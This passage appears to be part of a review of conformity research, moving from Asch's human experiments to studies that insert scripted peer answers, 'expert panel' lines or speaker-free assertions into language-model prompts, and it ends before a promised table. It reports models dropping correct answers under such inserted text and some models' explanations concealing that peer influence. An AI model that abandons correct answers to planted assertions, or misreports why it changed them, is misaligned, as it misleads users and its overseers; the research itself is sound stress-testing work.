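The same kind of script also works differently when robots play the majority. Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023) review several such studies in *Asch Meets HRI*, a plan for an experiment with industrial robot arms. Brandstetter and colleagues found that people conformed to a group of people but not to a group of humanoid robots. Vollmer and colleagues found the same in adults, but children aged seven to nine did follow the robots. In an online study by Elson and colleagues, which showed seven robots in a simulated video call, 52.1% of the 119 participants did not conform, compared with about a quarter of Asch's subjects. The subject's belief about who the peers are is therefore part of the treatment, even when the peers' answers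 are the same.

### What confederates cost

Subjects may see through the arrangement, and Asch went to some trouble to prevent this. A member of the majority recruited each subject by saying that an experiment was about to start and needed one more person. Others asked the experimenter to "clarify" instructions they had heard many times, and everyone promised to keep the experiment secret. Asch also discarded suspicious subjects, which was reasonable but could raise the conformity rate if people who notice a trick are also the least inclined to go along with a group. The effect must be small when only a few subjects are discarded, but it grows as the experiment becomes famous.

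Subjects can also form theories about an experiment without suspecting a plot. In interviews, many who had yielded told Asch they thought the others were "sheep" following the first person to answer. They were nearly right, because the first confederate had the answers on a small card and the rest copied him. Other subjects said they had yielded so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Asch had criticised earlier researchers because their subjects might merely have given the answers they thought good subjects should give, and his own design did not entirely avoid this problem.

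Another problem is that confederates already know what will happen, which may affect how they behave. Jarrett (2010), in *Asch's "conformity study" without the confederates*, notes that they may have acted stiltedly, and that some confederates will be more convincing than others, which could make replications disagree. Asch's confederates served with one subject after another, so nothing that happened in the room was new to them. His evidence suggests that this did little harm in his own task, since the results did not seem to depend on who was in the majority, on the experimenter's age or sex, or on the more active part the majority had played in earlier experiments. But his confederates only had to call out a number, so it would be risky to assume the same of confederates who have to hold a conversation.

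In a conversation, people adjust to each other. A listener who looks puzzled gets a fuller explanation, and a speaker who meets an objection may reconsider. Asch instructed his confederates not to adjust to the subject. Even when a subject dissented on all 12 critical trials, the others seemed as sure of themselves at the end as at the start.

Such consistency can itself be persuasive. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux put two confederates in groups with four real participants and had them call blue slides green. Mori, Miyazawa and colleagues report in *The Minority Confederate Induced Errors of the Majority Members* that when the confederates said "green" every time, the real participants did so on 8.42% of trials, compared with 0.25% in a control group. When the confederates said "green" on only four of every six occasions, the figure was 1.25%. They gave the wrong answer a third less often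 but lost most of their influence. A script that makes peers perfectly consistent therefore removes a source of noise but also strengthens the treatment.

Confederates do the least harm to an experiment when their part is short and does not depend on what the subject does, and when the researcher wants to know how people respond to something that rarely happens naturally. Asch's experiment meets these conditions fairly well, but an experiment on how two people reach an understanding does not, because the confederate already understands and does not really need the subject's answers.

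Only some of these problems apply when the subject is a model that reads text. A typed answer has no hesitation or false tone to reveal that it is scripted, although the model may still recognise the experiment. Fixed text is also perfectly consistent, but it cannot adjust to the subject. This hardly matters if the subject answers once, but it matters over several rounds.

### Sincere disagreement through filter glasses

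Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai found a way to produce a wrong majority without asking anyone to lie. In their 2010 experiment, 104 people took part in groups of four, each wearing one of two types of glasses similar to those used for 3-D films. A projector showed two overlapping images, and each type of glasses let through only one. Three members saw the same set of lines. The fourth, who always answered third, saw lines for which a different answer was correct. All four said aloud what they saw.

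The majority in this design consists of live, sampled peers. The researchers controlled their answers only by deciding what each person saw. Participants were still misled about the display, but nobody had to act a part. The method also overcomes the rarity of unanimous errors, because researchers can make sincere people contradict someone about a plain fact on any trial they choose.

According to Jarrett, women in the minority followed the majority on an average of 3.44 of the 12 key trials (29%), compared with 4.41 in Asch's experiment, while men did not follow it at all. The result for women suggests that Asch's effect does not depend on actors. The result for men is harder to interpret, partly because so few men were in the minority. Each group of four had one person in the minority, so there were 26 such people in total. Adetula and colleagues count 40 men among the participants. If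 the groups were single-sex, as they were in a later study of 264 pupils recorded in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, only ten men were in the minority.

Apart from having no confederates, the experiment differed from Asch's in that it took place in Japan half a century later and the members of each group knew one another. Mori and Arai regard this familiarity as a strength, since people mostly conform among friends and colleagues and seldom among total strangers. But Asch writes that at the first of his three colleges, the confederates were often acquaintances of the subject and sometimes friends, and the error rate there was not significantly different from the rates at the other two. Acquaintance alone is therefore a doubtful explanation for the Japanese men's results.

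A second disagreement concerns unanimity. In a comment on the Association for Psychological Science page *Asch Lives On* (2011), someone writing on behalf of Mori and Arai reports that people conformed equally often whether or not the majority was unanimous, and concludes that Asch's findings need re-examination. This conclusion seems too strong. Asch instructed the partner to disagree with the majority on every trial, whereas the majority in the filter-glasses experiment split only when one of its members made a mistake. A single mistake gives the person in the minority less support than a partner who disagrees with the majority every time. Mistakes are also more likely when the lines are hard to see, and the person in the minority may be less sure of the answer on those trials too.

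Sincere majorities made mistakes in these experiments more often than the researchers expected. Mori and colleagues considered whether the glasses made the lines harder to judge, or whether people erred on purpose to spare a friend the embarrassment of being the only one who was wrong. They tested the second idea by reversing Asch's design, placing one scripted confederate among three real participants. Over video calls, 12 groups had a confederate who gave wrong answers on six of nine trials, and nine groups had none. On those six trials, real participants made 18 errors in 216 answers with a confederate and 14 in 222 without, a difference well within chance.

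The comparison failed because two of the nine groups without a confederate accounted for 11 of the 14 errors. Mori and colleagues think that an accidental mistake early in the session set off others, so the person who made it was an unwitting confederate. They removed those two groups, counted all nine trials instead of six, and then found a significant difference. This proves little, because removing the groups with the most errors from one side of a comparison lowers that side's error rate whatever the cause. Their test also treated every answer as independent, although the errors had clustered by group. The experiment is a good example of peer-behaviour variance, because with 21 small groups, two unplanned strings of mistakes were enough to hide any effect of the confederates' planned mistakes.

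Researchers could apply the principle of the glasses to language models by giving the peers a slightly altered question, so that the answer they reach without a script is wrong for the subject's version.

### A partner with a chosen amount of variance

Researchers can also control how much a peer's answers vary, instead of fixing the answers or leaving them to the peer. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, used a simulated partner whose answers varied by a preset amount.

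Their 75 participants watched two red dots flash up on a line, between 8 and 16 cm apart, and touched the screen to reproduce the distance. They then saw a partner's estimate and chose a final answer anywhere between the two. If the participant's first answer was d centimetres from the partner's and the final answer moved a centimetres towards it, then

influence = a ÷ d

so 0 means ignoring the partner and 1 means adopting the partner's answer. A third of the participants believed that the partner was another person, a third a humanoid robot that they had met beforehand, and a third a computer.

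All the estimates came from one algorithm. On each trial it drew a number from a normal distribution centred on the true length, with a standard deviation of 1.52 cm. The researchers set this spread 25% below that of people in a pilot study so that the partner would seem competent but not perfect. A draw within 0.5 cm of the participant's own answer left little room for influence, so in half of these cases the algorithm drew again until it got a number farther away. The researchers kept the other half because a partner who never agreed would have looked suspicious. In total, 7% of trials were this close, which implies about 14% without the redrawing.

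Zonca and colleagues showed the supposed human partner's answer after 1.50 to 1.75 seconds and the robot's or computer's after 2.50 to 2.75 seconds. Participants knew that the experimenters had added an arbitrary delay. Interviews afterwards suggested that they had all believed the story about the partner.

Average influence was 0.35 for the robot, 0.26 for the computer and 0.23 for the supposed human, though all three used the same algorithm. In every group, people gave the partner's estimates less weight than their own, though their own were off by about 20% of the length and the partner's by about 10%.

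Because the partner's answers varied, the researchers could also see how influence changed with the size of the disagreement. When the gap between the two estimates grew by a tenth of the true length, influence fell by 4.4 percentage points for the computer and 3.0 for the robot, but only 0.6 for the human. Zonca and colleagues suggest that social norms, as well as judgements of accuracy, govern how people treat a human partner. The slopes should be interpreted with some caution, since a large gap can come from the participant's own error as well as the partner's draw.

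Redrawing also makes the partner's answer depend on the participant's, so the two influence each other, and it shifts the partner's estimates away from the distribution that the researchers chose. This distortion is small because redrawing affected only 7% of trials. A bigger difference from a real partner is that the algorithm's errors were independent of the participant's, whereas two people looking at the same dots may both overestimate the distance. A researcher who had measured that shared bias could build it into the partner's distribution as well.

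## Scripted peer answers placed in a model's prompt

Researchers choose the scripted peers' answer in different ways. Some, including Zhu and colleagues, pick a wrong answer at random. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) do the same in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, computed the wrong answer from the subject's own answer. Two other designs have no wrong answer. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had a group vote on which fruit to display in a room. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, replaced the group with one colleague or client who disputed the subject's estimate of an account balance.

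| Study | Peers | How the peers' answer is chosen | Wording | What the researchers vary | How the subject answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 to 9 | Random wrong option, redrawn for each group size | Bare answer, or one of three tones | Group size, tone, a dissenter | Greedy decoding |
| Weng and colleagues | 6 | One wrong option for all | 21 stock phrasings | The peers' record in earlier rounds, size of the majority | Sampled, three runs |
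| Song and colleagues | Varies | Computed from the subject's answer and option probabilities | Answers in a quiz transcript | Support or opposition, past agreement, group size | First answer by majority over several samples |
| Qu and colleagues | 6 | Random wrong option | Random names, stock phrasings | Split of the answers, authority labels | Greedy decoding, three seeds |
| *LLMs Trust Their Own* | 7 | One wrong option for all | Answer, with or without a group label | Group labels, an ally | Answer only, or reasoning first |
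| *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* | 1, 2, 5 or 10 | The word of a pair that the subject chose less often alone | List of answers | Closeness of the word in meaning, group size | Sampled 100 times per question |
| Bito and colleagues | Varies | The opposite of a preference assigned to the subject | List of answers | Whether the vote is public, and its consequences | Sampled 120 times per condition |
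| Wang | 1 | "Too high" or "too low" | A message from someone in a stated role | The speaker's role, direction, a career inducement | An estimate before and after |

Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Under sampling, the model picks each piece at random according to its probabilities, so the answer can vary.

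### The first benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Conformity rose as more peers gave the same wrong answer. When the peers gave randomly chosen wrong answers that didn't agree, adding more peers had little effect on Llama 3's accuracy.

Llama 3 also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects of MMLU. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues kept questions that the model had initially answered correctly. Random guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, so more of the correct answers in hard subjects were lucky guesses. The confidence data fit this explanation, because the models had given higher probability to their first answers on questions where they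 never conformed.

Small changes in wording had large effects on conformity. A peer who said "I think it is Kings" drew more conformity than one who gave only the name. Compared with the neutral phrasing, hesitant phrasing lowered conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the list of individual answers with one sentence from the organiser, saying that all earlier participants had chosen B. Conformity fell substantially, although the sentence gave the same information as the list.

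BenchForm, the benchmark from Weng and colleagues, has 3,299 questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They tested 11 models, and a twelfth in an appendix. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the rate of harmful revision ranged from 9.2% for Llama 3.1 70B to 95.1% for Qwen2 7B.

On balance, Llama 3.1 70B moved away from the peers' answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It answered 64.1% of questions correctly alone, 73.7% when all the peers were wrong and 45.4% when they were all right. These figures suggest that its low rate does not reflect independence.

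In BenchForm's Trust condition, the peers all answer correctly for five rounds and then all answer wrongly. In the Doubt condition, they are wrong for five rounds and then right. The researchers also scripted the tested model's own responses in the earlier rounds. Across the largest models of five families, the average conformity rate was 23.5% with no earlier rounds, 31.3% with Trust and 47.2% with Doubt.

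Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but the peers in the Doubt condition finish with the right answer. A subject that was right alone and wrong at the end has therefore rejected the group's answer. The 47.2% shows that a bad record can make models ignore good advice, but it does not measure conformity to the peers' final answer. A good record raised harmful revision from 14.7% to 44.4% in Llama 3 70B but lowered it from 39.7% to 28.4% in Gemma 2 27B, so it did not always make the peers more persuasive.

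Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain answers on which they had conformed. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, while Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's explanations to detect peer influence and need to compare its answers.

### Whether peers mislead more than they help

A model that sees its peers' answers may abandon a correct answer or fix a wrong one. Qu and colleagues measured both effects using four open models and 2,500 questions. Each model answered alone, then saw answers from six peers and answered again, with its first answer still in the conversation. The peers' answers were all correct, all wrong, or mixed.

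Models changed 15.6% of their initially right answers to wrong ones (harmful revision) with the mixed group of peers, and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. They changed 32.7% of their initially wrong answers to right ones (beneficial revision) with the mixed group, and 51.5% when the peers were unanimously right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They add that the initially wrong questions are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that could help a model solve them.

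The makeup of the mixed group is another reason not to conclude from the gap between 47 and 19 points alone that models are more receptive to wrong answers. Three of its peers give the right answer, and the other three each give a different wrong one. Replacing it with a unanimously correct group adds three votes for the right answer, while replacing it with a unanimously wrong group removes three right votes and takes one wrong option from at most one vote to six. The misleading change is therefore larger.

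The mixed group also changes how the individual models compare:

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 91.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 61.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 9.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 7.9 points |

Mistral appears far more conformist than Gemma 2 when all the peers are wrong, but unanimity increases how often they change their answers by about the same amount. Mistral often changes its answers anyway, and revised 44.3% of them when all six peers said only that they were unsure. Qwen2.5 followed unanimous groups almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right.

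Song and colleagues built their benchmark, KAIROS, around each subject's own beliefs. They first record the subject's answer and the probability it gives to each option. Their published procedure then gives each peer one of three roles at random:

- A supporter repeats the subject's answer, right or wrong.
- A hard opponent gives the most probable wrong option other than the subject's answer.
- An easy opponent gives the least probable wrong option if the subject was right, and the correct answer if the subject was wrong.

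Each peer also has a history of agreeing with the subject in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of earlier rounds. Song and colleagues call this percentage the peer's trust level, although it measures agreement with the subject, whose answers may have been wrong.

They report that models typically lose more right answers than they gain after seeing their peers' answers. The random roles make this likely. On questions with at least three options, a peer is right a third of the time on average, whether or not the subject was. A subject that gets 60 of 100 questions right alone and then copies a randomly chosen peer on every question will lose 40 right answers and gain about 13. Any subject that is right more often than its peers will get fewer answers right by copying them, so the result reflects the peers' accuracy as much as the model's judgement.

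Tailoring the peers also means that two models are shown different peer answers to the same questions. This makes the pressure more comparable in one respect, since each model is shown the alternative it is most likely to choose. But a difference between two models' scores can come from the peer answers as well as from how the models responded to them.

### Allies and labels

*LLMs Trust Their Own* keeps the same unanimous wrong answers but varies who appears to give them. It tests 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-judgment task. With seven unlabelled peers, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases on average, and in 6.7% when they reasoned before answering. Llama 3.2 3B conformed in 40.8% of cases, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without that model, the average is about 10.8%, assuming each model has equal weight.

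The researchers then told the subject that it belonged to a group. It might be in Group Blue, or an AI assistant among humans and other AI assistants, or one of several models from its own family. Every peer carried a label as well. In some conditions, an ally gave the right answer:

| | No ally | Ally from the subject's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority from the subject's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
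| Wrong majority from the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models conformed more to their own group and less to the other, even when the groups were distinguished only by colour. The exception was a human majority, which AI subjects followed 11.8% of the time, not significantly different from the 13.3% for unlabelled peers. People show the same pattern much more strongly. In an experiment by Abrams and colleagues that *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites, 58% conformed to their own group and 8% to the other, compared with 32% without labels.

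The 21.4% is the most surprising figure in the table, because adding a peer who gives the right answer made the models wrong more often. The 5.2% is easier to understand, because the subject made fewer mistakes when an ally from its own group gave the right answer, much as Asch's subjects did. Requiring the models to reason first removed most of the effects of the labels, but an ally from the subject's group still reduced conformity to a majority from the other group.

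Allies have had different effects in other scripted experiments. Zhu and colleagues added a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer, and conformity fell clearly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In BenchForm's Trust condition, replacing one of six wrong peers with a dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's harmful revision rate from about 30% to 39.9%. That dissenter had been wrong in the earlier rounds while the others were right, which gave some reason to distrust the one peer who was now correct. An ally's effect therefore depends on the label and record the researcher gives it.

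Qu and colleagues tested another kind of label by giving some of six peers titles such as "research director". All the peers with titles gave the same answer, and the rest gave the opposite one. As the number of peers with titles went from one to five, revisions towards their answer rose by about 30 percentage points. This increase combines the effect of titles with the effect of votes, because the peers giving that answer also went from a minority of one to a majority of five. In the mixed group, which allows a cleaner comparison, giving one peer a title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6%.

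### Asking one question many times

Greedy decoding can hide a large change in a model's probabilities or exaggerate a small one. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives the right one a probability of 95% alone and 55% after seeing its peers' answers. Greedy decoding produces the right answer both times, so the researcher records no conformity. If the probabilities were 52% and 48%, the researcher would record a switch to the wrong answer.

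*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* avoids this by sampling repeatedly. One of its ten fill-in-the-blank sentences is "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ___." The six models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

Each subject model first filled in the blank freely 100 times. Words that appeared in at least 5% of its answers counted as its preferred words. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied words that the subject had never written, at three distances in meaning from its favourite. The researchers then set up a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers. The subject answered it alone, then again after all the peers had chosen the word of the pair that the subject had picked less often. The conformity shift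 is the rise in the share of answers that gave the peers' word.

For pairs that included the model's favourite word, the results with ten peers were:

| Word the peers chose | Average shift | Questions with a significant increase at some group size |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the model's preferred words | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Never written, near in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Never written, medium distance | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
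| Never written, far in meaning | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

The difference between near and medium words was not statistically significant, but the drop from medium to far was. When the peers chose another of the model's preferred words, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A model that changes its description of the soup from "delicious" to "tasty" because ten others said so has conformed but has hardly made a mistake, so these shifts are not error rates. Asch's majority gave plainly wrong answers. The far words are probably the closest equivalent here, and they drew almost no conformity, but ten sentences of one type are too few to show that frontier models would resist every plainly wrong majority.

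### Pressure without a right answer

Bito and colleagues tried to isolate normative influence by asking a question with no right answer. In the prompt, the subject is one of 20 people at a meeting who vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The subject privately prefers the apple, but the people it has asked prefer the banana. The researchers also ran every condition with the fruits swapped.

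With four peers, four of the six models followed the others more often when their vote was public than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public vote, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of these changes. Publicity and evaluation give no information about the fruit, so these results are decent evidence that something other than the peers' information matters. It is less clear whether this effect resembles a human wish for approval, since a model may also treat a mention of publicity or evaluation as a hint about how the prompt's author wants it to behave. The experiment also assigns the model its preference, which may be easier to give up than an answer the model reached itself.

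Wang tested 12 model settings from four model families in a professional scenario. The model plays a senior associate on an audit of a fictional manufacturer and estimates an account balance. In one case, the company has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. Someone then tells the model that its estimate is too high or too low, without offering new evidence. Under auditing standards, such an objection from a client carries no weight, so Wang measured how far the estimate moved.

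The models yielded to the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings not to the client's chief financial officer. They revised less when the challenge included a career inducement, which their responses described as a threat to their independence. Some models moved only towards the more conservative estimate, while others moved in both directions.

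Wang expected the subject to defer to people inside its firm and resist outsiders, but the external reviewer influenced it. A simpler explanation is that the client has a stake in the figure and the reviewer does not. Human auditors responded differently in an experiment by Lord and DeZoort that Wang describes. Pressure from a superior made them more willing to approve a misstated balance, but pressure from peers had no significant effect.

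The peers in Wang's study are scripted, but a single person raises the objection, so there is no majority. This makes the results hard to compare with those from groups of six or seven. Wang's results also come from six cases at one fictional company.

### The same models under different scripts

Because every research team writes its own script, studies may disagree about the same model. Two models that appear in more than one study allow a rough test. Weng and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both used six named peers who gave the same wrong answer, and both counted harmful revisions out of the questions that the model got right alone:

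| Model | Weng and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 79.6% |

The two studies differ on which model is more conformist. They also differ on Qwen2 7B, which had the highest rate in BenchForm, at 95.1%, but which Zhu and colleagues describe as one of their more resistant models.

We can't attribute all of this to the scripts, because the studies also differed in other ways. Weng and colleagues used compressed versions of the open models and sampled their answers, while Qu and colleagues decoded greedily. The questions only partly overlap, and the choice of task alone can have a large effect. When BenchForm's peers unanimously gave wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 99.0% on a task about when someone was free during a day, and from 78.3% to 34.0% on film recommendations. The prompts also differed. Qu and colleagues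 left the model's first answer in the conversation, where it could act as an anchor, and their peers gave only a letter, while BenchForm's peers repeated the full text of the option.

Experiments that change one thing at a time better show which parts of a script matter. The choice of the wrong answer probably matters most. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, the average shift ranged from 0 to 49 points depending on the wrong answer chosen. A study that draws the wrong option at random will mix tempting answers with silly ones, in proportions that depend on the questions.

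The wording of the instructions can also matter a lot. Weng and colleagues kept the peers' lines the same but replaced the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" with one that described a thoughtful and independent thinker, and GPT-4o's harmful revision rate in the Trust condition fell from 37.9% to 23.8%.

The number of peers is less likely to explain why these studies disagree, because the average shift in the frontier models levelled off at about five peers and most designs with unanimous groups use six or seven. Group size would matter more when comparing them with a study that used only one or two peers.

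Relative effects may be more stable than absolute rates. Asking models to reason before answering reduced conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, and harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% in the experiments by Qu and colleagues. The starting rates differ almost fivefold, partly because the measures and models differ. The relative reductions are similar, at 50% and 43%, but two studies are too few to establish a rule. Qu and colleagues also found that models that reasoned first were less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right.

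### From the effect of a script to its frequency

These experiments show how a known input affects a model, but not how often a model in use will encounter it. Weng and colleagues similarly call BenchForm a necessary but not sufficient test, because agents in real systems may not see the others' answers before giving their own. Qu and colleagues note that the scripted peers in their experiments never explain their answers or reply.

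The measured loss of right answers was 15.6% with a mixed group and 62.9% with a unanimously wrong one. If a model met only these two kinds of group, and 5% of groups were unanimously wrong, it would lose about 18% of its right answers. If half were, it would lose about 39%. Choosing between these estimates requires data on what peers say when their answers are not scripted.

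## Control experiments on what a scripted transcript measures

A prompt in which six peers choose B repeats the words "The answer is B" six times. A model that switches to B may be responding to the peers or only to the repeated words. It may also be reproducing the conformity described in the many accounts of Asch's experiment it may have seen in training. Two studies tested these possibilities by keeping the peers' answers fixed and changing something else in the prompt.

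### Removing the speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) kept the wrong answer but removed the speakers who gave it. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Their 2,500 questions came from seven datasets covering science, professional knowledge, common misconceptions and four kinds of reasoning puzzle.

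Each model answered every question twice. The first time, Hu and Qu recorded the probability the model gave to each option letter and took the most probable letter as its answer. They then added that answer to the conversation, inserted a block of text and asked again. As with greedy decoding, random sampling could not change the answer, but asking twice could, so in a baseline condition they only asked the model to double-check.

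In the main conditions, the block had six lines that all asserted the same wrong option, the one that the model itself had rated most probable. Only the presentation differed:

| Inserted text | Example | Harmful revision |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | None | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | "Please review the question carefully." | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | "The answer is B." | 66.5% |
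| Wrong answer, numbered people | "Person 1: The answer is B." | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, named peers | "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is B." | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer, expert panel | "Expert 1: The answer is B." | 79.4% |

The models abandoned two thirds of their correct answers when the prompt mentioned nobody. The expert panel raised the rate of abandoned answers by another 12.9 percentage points, mostly because of a sentence introducing "a panel of expert professors". On questions where the model had been less than 90% sure, labelling each line "Expert" added 1.9 points, and the introductory sentence added another 8.8.

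Numbering the people lowered the average rate of harmful revision by about nine percentage points, but the rate rose in two of the six models. It went from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 42.0% to 48.5% in Gemma 2 9B. It fell in the other four, most of all in Qwen2.5 7B, from 91.8% to 60.9%. Half of the models belong to the Qwen family, and if each of the four families had equal weight, the average drop would be only about four points.

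### Paraphrases, impossible options and repeated lines

Hu and Qu tested whether several features of the text explained the result. When they worded each of the six lines differently, harmful revision was 65.9%, so the effect does not depend on exact repetition. It does depend on the lines asserting a real option, because the rate fell to 15.2%, below that for the neutral reminders, when they asserted one that didn't exist, such as E on a four-option question.

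When the asserted answer was a randomly chosen wrong option instead of the model's preferred one, the rate was still 60.7%. In the fill-in-the-blank experiment on frontier models, by contrast, ten peers had no effect when they chose a word far from the model's own. The models and tasks differ too much to explain why the results differ.

Another experiment compared one bare line, repeated up to six times, with the same number of differently named speakers. It used only Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two of the datasets:

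| Who gives the wrong answer | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the same bare line each time) | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker on each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single line with no speaker influenced the models more than six named speakers did. Hu and Qu's working hypothesis is that models treat repeated assertions as independent evidence. The results without a speaker don't support this, because the effect shrank as the line was repeated. One assertion seems to have been enough, and repeating it may have made the text seem stranger, which is their own explanation for the decline. Their practical warning still holds, since a model's response to six agreeing lines doesn't show that it treated them as six independent opinions.

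They also reversed the experiment and asserted the right answer. With six bare lines, the models corrected 63.1% of the answers that had been wrong but abandoned 25.7% of the answers that had been right, even though the inserted text agreed with them. The models can't have abandoned right answers by adopting the asserted one, so some of the 66.5% in the main condition is probably due to disruption rather than persuasion. Persuasion is likely the larger part, since the average probability of the asserted wrong option rose from 0.06 to 0.85 in the harmful revisions that Hu and Qu analysed.

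### Whether text without a speaker has a social meaning

Hu and Qu use "speaker-free" to mean only that the text names no person, group, status or majority. Readers still normally assume that an assertion such as "The answer is B" comes from somebody. With the peers deleted, a model might treat it as a correction from the user, because it comes directly before the request to answer again. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy, and usually study it separately from conformity to peers.

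Some of the controls make it less likely that the models took the wrong answer for the user's opinion. Hu and Qu presented the same wrong answer as part of a corrupted log (67.7% harmful revision), an unknown webpage (74.8%) or a retrieved reference (80.4%). It would be odd to take a line in a corrupted log for the user's opinion. In a smaller test on two models, they put a short description of the source before six identical lines. Harmful revision was 97.0% with no description, 91.5% for "a person", 98.9% for "a retrieved reference" and still 52.0% when the prompt called the text an unrelated random string. The models thus gave more weight to text that looked like evidence.

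Hu and Qu also argue that the bare lines can't work by implying an unnamed speaker, because they had nearly the maximum effect without any description of a source. This argument is weaker, because a model that treated the lines as a correction from the user would show the same pattern. Even a log or a webpage might seem like a hint when an examiner presents it right after the first answer.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) introduces the text as "some other candidate answer text", which is less like a correction, and compares it with the same content attributed to six named people. The model answers in one to three sentences, so it can adopt part of a claim without switching options. Two of the three authors also wrote the no-speaker study, so this isn't an independent test of the idea.

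Open-ended answers bring a further problem, because someone must judge whether the answer has changed. Guerra and colleagues found that judge models rated an identical answer differently depending on whether they could see what the peers had said. Hu and Qu used a judge model in their own open-ended check, where the no-speaker text produced 75.4% harmful revision. That figure supports the main result less strongly than it appears to, because it was only 26.5 points above the rate for a plain request to answer again. The difference implies that about 49% of right answers became wrong with no inserted answer.

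The experiment shows that most of the effect doesn't require a speaker, but not that models ignore speakers when they are present. A label such as "Person 1" may lead the model to treat an otherwise unexplained statement as somebody's opinion. Subtracting the no-speaker rate from the rate with peers assumes that the model responds to the text itself the same way in both cases.

There is good evidence that the speaker's identity can affect conformity even when the text is the same. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models followed a unanimous wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it shared their arbitrary colour label and 4.2% when it had the other colour. The peers' answers were identical in the two conditions, so only the labels can explain the difference. But every condition included speakers, so the study can't show how much of the conformity would remain without them.

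### How far the no-speaker result extends

Hu and Qu needed the probability of each option, which open models provide, and they leave the leading commercial models to future work. Size is a poor guide to how those models would behave. Within the Qwen family, harmful revision without a speaker rose with size, from 62.1% to 73.3% to 91.8%, but the pattern did not hold across families. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, where the peers were present, the four models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed in 7.1% of cases, compared with 27.8% for the two smallest.

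The questions were also hard for these models, which answered fewer than half correctly the first time. Lucky guesses could therefore inflate the rate of harmful revision, but they can't explain most of it. Among correct answers to which a model had given a probability above 99%, bare text still overturned between 52% and 70%.

The rates also depend heavily on the procedure, which is a bigger reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B appear in both studies. When the peers were presented as numbered people, Hu and Qu found harmful revision rates of 77.8%, 48.5% and 60.9%, respectively. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, none of the three conformed in more than 16.9% of cases, although the peers' lines looked much the same. That study asked each question afresh, while Hu and Qu left the model's first answer in the conversation and had the peers always choose the model's most tempting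 error. Hu and Qu also counted every change to a wrong answer. Two thirds is therefore not a general estimate of the share of conformity that does not depend on a speaker.

### Naming the experiment

A model may also respond to being in an experiment. Bose's PsyAgentBench, which scripts its peers partly to remove variance in their behaviour, tests this by changing the system prompt. In the named condition, the prompt tells the model that it is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the unnamed condition, the prompt describes the same task as a routine group exercise.

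Bose crossed this factor with the content of the task. One version used Asch's familiar lines, and the other asked the model to match strings of invented symbols, which it was less likely to have seen in training. A third factor was a one-sentence personality. The agreeable persona was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", the disagreeable one was sceptical and comfortable with disagreement, and some models were given no persona.

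The 20 random seeds for each combination set the order of the items and, where there was a choice, which items appeared. The table shows how often three open models followed five unanimous wrong confederates:

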